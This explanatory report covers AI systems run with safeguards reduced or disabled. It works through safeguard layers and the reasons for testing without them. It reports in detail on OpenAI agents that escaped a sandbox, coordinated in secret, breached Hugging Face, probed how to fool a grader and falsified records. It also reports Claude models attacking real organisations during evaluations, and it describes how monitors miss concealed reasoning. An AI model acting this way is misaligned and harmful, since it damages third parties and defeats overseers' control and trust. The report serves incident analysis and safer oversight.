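# AI systems with safeguards reduced or disabled, and how to document and operate them

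## What safeguards an AI system has and what it means to reduce them

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as programs that check requests and answers, limits on what the model can access, and people who review logs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice from an association of large AI developers, describes these as complementary layers, because developers do not trust any one of them to be enough on its own.

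Production safeguards are all the safeguards that run when a company offers a model to ordinary customers. A system is in reduced-safeguard mode whenever any of these is missing, whether or not anyone chose this. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its settings, such as the developer, a business customer or a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

### One request through every layer

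A security engineer who has found a flaw in her employer's server software might ask a model for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove that the repair is urgent. An intruder could send an identical request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do this work daily, but attackers do it too, and the difference lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The wording of a request doesn't establish either, so the first layer of safeguards concerns the account.

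Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows exploit development only for organisations, and only in the upper two of its three access tiers. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a setting for these accounts in which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow. Suppose the engineer has an ordinary account in good standing.

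Her message next reaches a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, would probably block her request. Anthropic intends them to block exploit development until it has better ways to restrict access to known good actors, and it deliberately sets them with a safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests. OpenAI uses two tiers for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. A fast classifier checks only whether a message involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares Astra's reply with the safety policy and can block the reply.

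If the request gets through, the model reads it together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation. An operator can use the system prompt to set the scope of a task, meaning which systems and people the model may interact with and which actions it may take. For example, the scope might be limited to a single test server. Developers can also change the system prompt during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a classifier that detects likely attempts to write malware and can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt, which steer the answer without stopping it.

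The next safeguard is the model's own safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and stay within its instructions. OpenAI tested this layer alone, without the production classifiers, using a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts came from attacks on earlier models. An engineer's plain request is easier for the model to refuse than any of these jailbreaks.

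If the model starts to write the exploit anyway, more classifiers check the answer. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read Astra's activations, the internal numerical states that produce the text. When the pattern of activations suggests harmful content, the system holds the text back from the user while it runs another check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

A model that can run programs may try the exploit as well as write it, so limits on its tools and network access matter. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other systems. The Frontier Model Forum lists restricted file access, limited network access, human approval before code runs and time limits on unattended work. It says such limits can contain the damage when other safeguards fail, but the limits can fail too. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges built on the kinds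 of software that OpenAI's own internal systems use to confine programs and filter traffic. Astra broke 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken one. OpenAI puts further barriers around that software so that it does not rely on the software alone.

The last safeguards are monitoring and human review. For Astra, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as the model works and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own alignment as the main protection against unauthorised actions and monitoring as an additional one. Harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits may receive deeper automated review, and sometimes manual review, and can lose access.

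The monitor's coverage depends on the product. It does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another, it cannot pause some of the requests it checks. "Production safeguards" therefore differ slightly for each way of accessing the same model, so a test record that lists them as "on" also needs to name the interface the testers used.

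With everything running, the engineer will very likely leave without her exploit. In its default configuration Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

### The same request with layers missing

If an operator switches off the classifiers, the account check, system prompt, safety training, sandbox and monitor remain, but the outcome depends mostly on whether the model itself refuses. On OpenAI's jailbreak set, Astra failed to refuse about one time in twelve and GPT-5.6 Sol about four times in ten. A persistent user can also reword the request and try again.

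Switching off the classifiers can also take away part of the function of some remaining layers. Anthropic inserts extra instructions into a system prompt when a classifier triggers them, and reviews of suspicious accounts start from what automated systems have flagged. How much function is lost depends on which systems use the output of which others, and an operator who has switched off only the classifiers may not know that.

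Safeguards described as "off" may also still be running. For one set of tests, OpenAI kept its safeguards in observation-only mode, where they presumably still detect dangerous requests but don't block them. The engineer would notice no difference between this and fully disabled safeguards, but there could be a log for someone investigating an accident to read afterwards.

The third run uses a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. AI companies keep such versions for internal work. The engineer gets her exploit on the first request, to the extent that the model is able to write it. Classifiers, if they are on, can still catch the answer before it reaches her. They were off when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, measured the abilities of a helpful-only Astra for OpenAI. With that setup, no refusal training or classifier stops a harmful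 reply, and protection depends on who can log in, what can leave the sandbox and who reads the logs. A system prompt may still limit the model to a scope, since the model follows instructions, but the user's instructions could override it.

A compensating measure is a protection that an operator adds because another one is off. Cutting the network connection can serve as one. OpenAI tested Astra on a version of ExploitGym, a collection of exploit-writing tasks, that stays offline throughout each run, partly to reduce the ways out of the sandbox.

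### How safeguards come to be missing

Developers switch safeguards off for tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for a test when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Developers also relax safeguards for users they trust, and this would be the proper route for the engineer. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders, raises the share of proof-of-concept exploit requests that Astra completes from 2.4% to 92%. Much is still restricted at this level, and Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

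Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can remove its safeguards without permission. The developer's classifiers and monitors run on the developer's servers, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. The downloaded model keeps its safety training, but that training is shallow. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, quickly undid it.

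Finally, safeguards can weaken even when nobody changes their settings. Attackers find new ways around a filter, and updates can also make safeguards less effective. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. If a team replaced the model but kept the old classifier, the classifier would still run but would probably catch less.

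These routes leave different records. Somebody decides to run a test and can write down when it starts and ends. Trusted access leaves an application and an account. The developer of a downloadable model usually has no way of knowing which safeguards its users have removed. When safeguards decline gradually, even the operator does not know, and only repeated testing will detect the change.

### Why developers test without safeguards

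Refusals lower a model's test score without reducing what it can do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge, the lack of which could hold back someone trying to create a biological threat. It set its warning threshold at 80%, a consensus score of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted all refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. The adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong, and OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to be of much further use. Still, a developer who relied on the raw score could underestimate what a user might obtain by getting around the refusals.

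Testing a helpful-only version avoids this guesswork. OpenAI did so for harder tasks in biological design, an area where it has trained its models to refuse often. The two versions scored similarly. On predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40; on predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.45 and 0.42. All four scores are below OpenAI's provisional thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. With refusals removed, the company can more confidently attribute the low scores to limited ability, although it says that better prompting or further training could always bring out more ability.

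Developers also want to know how each layer performs alone. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to see whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers both separately and together, because separate tests locate each layer's weakness and combined tests can expose faults that arise only when the layers interact. It adds that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that their estimates are cautious.

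Results from tests run without production safeguards do not describe the product on sale. In one experiment, OpenAI placed decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cautions that such figures describe the test conditions, "not normal production use". This caveat is fair for a customer deciding whether to use the model, but it offers little reassurance about the test itself or about anyone else who runs the model without those safeguards.

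Both kinds of figure can appear in one system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits and safeguards. SecureBio's capability scores for Astra come from runs with the classifiers off. SecureBio also found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal. The exploit-writing results in OpenAI's announcement come from a third configuration, identified in a note there as Daybreak Blue access rather than the default. Readers need such notes to tell which version of the system a number belongs to.

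### Five questions for every case

Tests, customer programmes and slow failures look quite unlike one another, and the following questions make them comparable.

1. What was off? A useful answer names the layer, the product or test set-up, and the period, and makes clear whether the safeguard was absent, relaxed or only observing.

2. How did the system behave? The main point is whether it stayed within its scope. If anyone has run the same model under the same conditions with its safeguards on, that comparison belongs here too.

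3. What did the operators and the model know about the situation? This can change the result. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and in some runs added a message that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote down less reasoning, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions caught all of them.

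4. Who watched, and how quickly could they act? In August 2026 OpenAI described monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces something concerning, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams.

5. What was the fallback, the safer state or substitute system to which operation passes when something fails or a limit is reached? In the OpenAI procedure just described, staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes should pause the activity. A gentler version appears in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for its early-2026 model GPT-5.3-Codex: suspicious requests went to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the request log showed which model had answered. The question also covers the loss of a safeguard itself. If the server that runs a classifier crashes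 at night, a system that fails closed stops answering, and one that fails open carries on without the check.

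## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber evaluation and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's newest models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. Several production safeguards were off for the test. The models were running as agents, meaning each worked through a long task on its own with tools such as a command line. In its incident report, published on 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Most of what outsiders know comes from that report, which is OpenAI's account of an incident in which its own decisions are at issue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated part of the incident.

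### What was off

OpenAI tested its models on a version of ExploitGym with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the classifiers that block high-risk cyber work in its products.

Two other production safeguards were missing. One was the production system prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, this prompt instructs the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, while agents in research tests get a shorter, generic prompt. The other was auto-review, a Codex mode in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm.

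OpenAI tested this way because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. That justifies leaving out the classifiers, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the prompt and the reviewer model. An instruction to leave other people's systems alone should not make a model worse at exploiting the target program, and a reviewer model can record its verdicts without blocking anything. Judging by OpenAI's description, the prompt and the reviewer were missing because research tests ordinarily run without them, possibly without anyone having decided to switch them off.

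OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of some large training runs, but according to its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had also relaxed an easily overlooked limit on how much work an agent may do. Some agents in the test could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

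OpenAI compensated for all this with a sandbox. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, and separate controls limited what it could reach over the network. An internal service supplied software packages so that agents could install them without contacting the internet. A conventional security tool monitored the infrastructure for suspicious activity. However, all the agents used the same package service, and many shared a login for it, so they were not fully isolated from one another despite their separate containers.

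Neither model in the test was a helpful-only model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was already on sale, so it had its usual safety training. OpenAI redacted some of METR's account of how the research model was trained, and outsiders cannot tell how much safety training it had.

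The agents had a stated scope. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

### The operating record, May to July

The first signs came in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files from the internet that the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the shared package service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning the service into a message board.

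By 26 May, agents in training had accessed the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both this access and the message board. OpenAI's chronology does not list a halt in response.

On 27 June the security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a cyber test is supposed to generate activity that looks like an attack. Agents had obtained administrator rights in the package service the day before the alert, and they kept using them for another week.

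This came to light late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity made the service unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They shut the service down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed the shared login from new research runs and closed the weakness the agents had used, which OpenAI reported to the service's developer.

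OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see how significant the communication between agents was. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, on 27 June, but that knowledge had not reached the people who needed it.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to METR, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents reached the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt package service had been up for less than two days. The earliest run METR later examined had started about three hours before.

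The rebuild erased the old messages but did not change the research model, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents had a board and unintended internet access. OpenAI believes that such experience during training probably made using the service as a board a more obvious idea to the model.

Between 8 and 13 July, agents got past the isolation meant to contain them, and from 11 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

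The attack ended before OpenAI detected it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including every one that METR identified as an important coordinator of the attack. METR could not find out why, but suspects that an external process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing an approaching limit. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

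The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual use of accounts in OpenAI's research infrastructure, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents running on a different internal model read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

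On 20 July OpenAI blocked all launches of the evaluation. Responders compared the stolen credentials they had found with those Hugging Face had found, and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI apparently had no complete list of where the model was in use.

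OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The 7 July restart may have mattered more than the 27 June advice, though the advice is the more striking of the two bad decisions. By the restart, staff had evidence that agents had taken over part of the infrastructure, but they treated this mainly as a software fault and repaired it. The restart kept the same tasks, long runs and model, and the model was capable of finding another fault.

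### Impossible tasks and long runs

After the incident, OpenAI checked which ExploitGym tasks any of its models had ever solved. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model had produced a correct answer over many attempts. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited with the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 of OpenAI's tasks, but only 198 went without a correct answer, and some of those may still be solvable. Both numbers could be right if agents sometimes obtained the hidden data in another way. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained it. If so, the test could not reliably distinguish exploits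 from cheating, even though OpenAI had switched off safeguards to get an accurate measurement.

OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working. An agent could be more likely to join the message board or the attack when its task was harder and when it reasoned more. This is a correlation in the records of one incident. Harder tasks take more reasoning, and agents with more time had more chances to come across the board, so the separate effects of these factors are hard to establish.

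The behaviour can be traced to the research model's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its interface offered no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the model. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure had also become more common in at least one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

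OpenAI therefore attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI had some control over each of these factors. It chose the tasks and the length of the runs, and its staff had seen the messages in May and June.

### How METR and Redwood read the same events

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

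METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers. Many held back because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would inspect their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a grader, but the agents set out to learn how to fool one. In METR's reading, the attack on Hugging Face grew mainly out of that effort.

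METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 agents showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence favours METR's reading but does not rule out OpenAI's. Hiding the answers better would address only one of the two motives.

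The agents did not attack because they misunderstood the scope. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the samples it checked, METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Agents sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. Wrong information about being offline, a factor in Anthropic's evaluations, did not cause this attack.

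The two reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI writes that agents tried to manipulate the record of their actions, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had successfully falsified a recorded action or output. OpenAI's statement comes in a passage about training, so the two reports may describe different runs. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. It saw no sign that agents had altered their records on a larger scale, but could not rule it out because better falsifications are harder to detect.

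METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators also needed a reduced-safeguard mode, because Sol's cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis until OpenAI switched them off. Hugging Face's own investigators had the same problem with the models they tried.

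### Would the missing safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its scope. OpenAI compared the generic research prompt with the production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could reduce such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline rate. OpenAI also ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI says its production classifiers would also have flagged the agents' high-risk work as unsafe.

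These results make it likely that the missing safeguards would have helped a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have been enough. OpenAI designed the tests after the event, knew what behaviour it was looking for and had an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research set-up. The incident report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear which was tested. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the results do not show which change had the effect. The experiments probably took place after OpenAI took the research model out of use on 25 July, in which case they did not include the model behind most of the attack.

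The figure is also a ratio, so the number of remaining attacks depends on the baseline. In OpenAI's separate decoy experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards attacked out-of-scope targets in 56% of tests. If a similar baseline applied here, 1% of it would still be about one run in 180. At that rate, more than 100 agents in a 20,000-agent test would attack an out-of-scope target, and in July one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. An operator can reasonably keep the production prompt on during a capability test, since doing so takes little effort, but it would be a mistake to treat the prompt as a replacement for containment.

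METR did not test how effective the safeguards were, which was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. It says only that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has argued for an independent investigation that would also trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. For now, OpenAI's own account is the only source on both questions.

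### The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards

Right after the halt, OpenAI paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It then cleared each kind of work separately. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

In the new monitoring, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which a model produces text. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. From 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses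 roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI had already applied a similarly cautious procedure to a model that its staff were using for work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, the day after responders began stopping the runs, describes how employees tried out a long-running model and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. The models in the cyber test had fewer safeguards and ran without such a procedure.

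The 30-minute rule sets a time limit for alerting staff to anything concerning that monitoring finds. It also sets a limit for pausing activity that staff cannot clear, but only for the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages staff about these alerts at any hour.

The second limit changes the decision that staff faced on 27 June. The responders had correctly understood from the alert that agents were misusing the package service, but the run continued. Under the new rule, staff may let a run continue only if they can show the alarm is false. This helps only if the system ranks such an alert among the most severe, and OpenAI was still writing the criteria for that ranking in August. Its draft triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which occurred in June.

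On 19 July, the rule would have made the response faster. It allows half an hour for a decision, but staff stopped the first run five and a half hours after the alert.

Under this rule, neither time limit starts until the monitor detects something. The first limit is a goal, and the second depends on tired people answering a page at night. OpenAI said in August that it was working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Frequent false alarms would also make the rule expensive, because staff must either disprove each one quickly or interrupt a costly run. Under that pressure, they may start to dismiss alarms too easily.

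OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result was also obtained after the fact. It is credible because agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but this kind of monitoring would be less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

Staff also need a way to carry out a decision to pause. OpenAI is building tools that find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. With such a tool, staff might have found the version of the research model that was still running on 29 July. The company also plans to decide in advance who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who approves restarts would have made clear who was responsible for the 7 July decision.

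OpenAI now requires the sandbox to use virtual machines for high-risk work and two independent layers of network isolation. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach. These changes are meant to keep any single failure from letting an agent escape.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run proceeds. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-backed argument about an activity's risks that is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries, because new abilities bring behaviour that is hard to foresee.

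The guidelines address several of the faults that came to light in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they include checking training tasks by hand and with AI agents, penalising models that exploit the test environment, and using models from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and find its weak points. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. This would answer some of METR's doubts about the records, although an agent that falsifies an output before the system records it would still leave a false entry. An alert should page a person and automatically pause the run.

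The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They would have applied to the May training runs, where the first signs appeared. The July breach came out of a capability evaluation, which on a strict reading would need its own safety case. Before the restart, someone would have had to explain in that safety case why a sandbox alone could make up for the missing classifiers, prompt and reviewer.

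In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI also said that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before more employees could use it. This condition protects the later stages, but a model being tested for the first time has not yet passed, so that stage has to rely more on containment and monitoring.

### What has changed since October

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the company's rules more fully. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the research environment or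 contact agents they should not be able to reach. It also says it has introduced safety cases, which were still a proposal in September.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same announcement, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research runs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement in carrying out a decision to stop a model, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and nobody gave one on 27 June.

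Containment failed again in September, on a smaller scale. An agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It now wants common standards requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed an agreed level of capability. For the first such level, it proposes criteria centred on how well people can monitor the models. It leaves open who would enforce the standards.

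## Anthropic's evaluations in which the model was told it was offline

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been offline, and Anthropic found that it had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber evaluations. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their sandbox, but the Claude models could reach the internet because the connection was open by mistake. Anthropic had told them in their prompts that they had no internet access.

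### The prompt and the network

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on security tests, built the environments. Anthropic's prompt described them as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it until July. It does not explain what either company thought the other was doing.

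Anthropic told the model it was offline, but another company had set up the network, and apparently nobody checked whether the statement was true before the runs started. Anthropic now accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse, as it usually does in capability tests. The models kept their safety training, and none was a helpful-only version. Running without classifiers was safe only if the network was closed. A record of the set-up would presumably have listed the classifiers as off and the network as closed, even though the network was open.

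Anthropic's prompts also did not specify which systems the models could touch or where they could look for the flag.

### How long it took to notice

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs broke into the same company's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

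Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) helps explain the delay. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random check of one run in ten would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six.

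The July review was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, far beyond its cyber tests, and found no other case of similar severity. The search was this wide partly because Anthropic had no reliable list of which tests had been online.

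### How the models reacted to signs of a real target

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July report, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted records.

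Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies to selected partners without cyber safeguards, published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database.

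The third, an internal research model, lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica, and broke into an outside company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic noted that more advanced models may have responded better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its later experiments make the pattern doubtful. For a longer analysis published on 9 September, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

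Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the models could solve only by going out of scope. Opus 4.7 took at least one severely harmful action in 22% of runs, and Mythos 5 in 82%. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, much lower than Mythos 5's rate but no lower than Opus 4.7's. Anthropic is cautious about the rates and the exact ranking because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

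### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models pursued only the task they had been given, used a connection that somebody else had left open, and had false information about where they were. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, agents knew they were attacking a real company without permission.

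This interpretation does not fit Opus 4.7, even on the facts Anthropic published in July, because the false statement about the internet cannot explain why the model continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic's September experiments suggest that it continued because of what it assumed about permission. Researchers edited the transcript and replayed the run from the edited point. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. Adding a notice on the company's own system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. An explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

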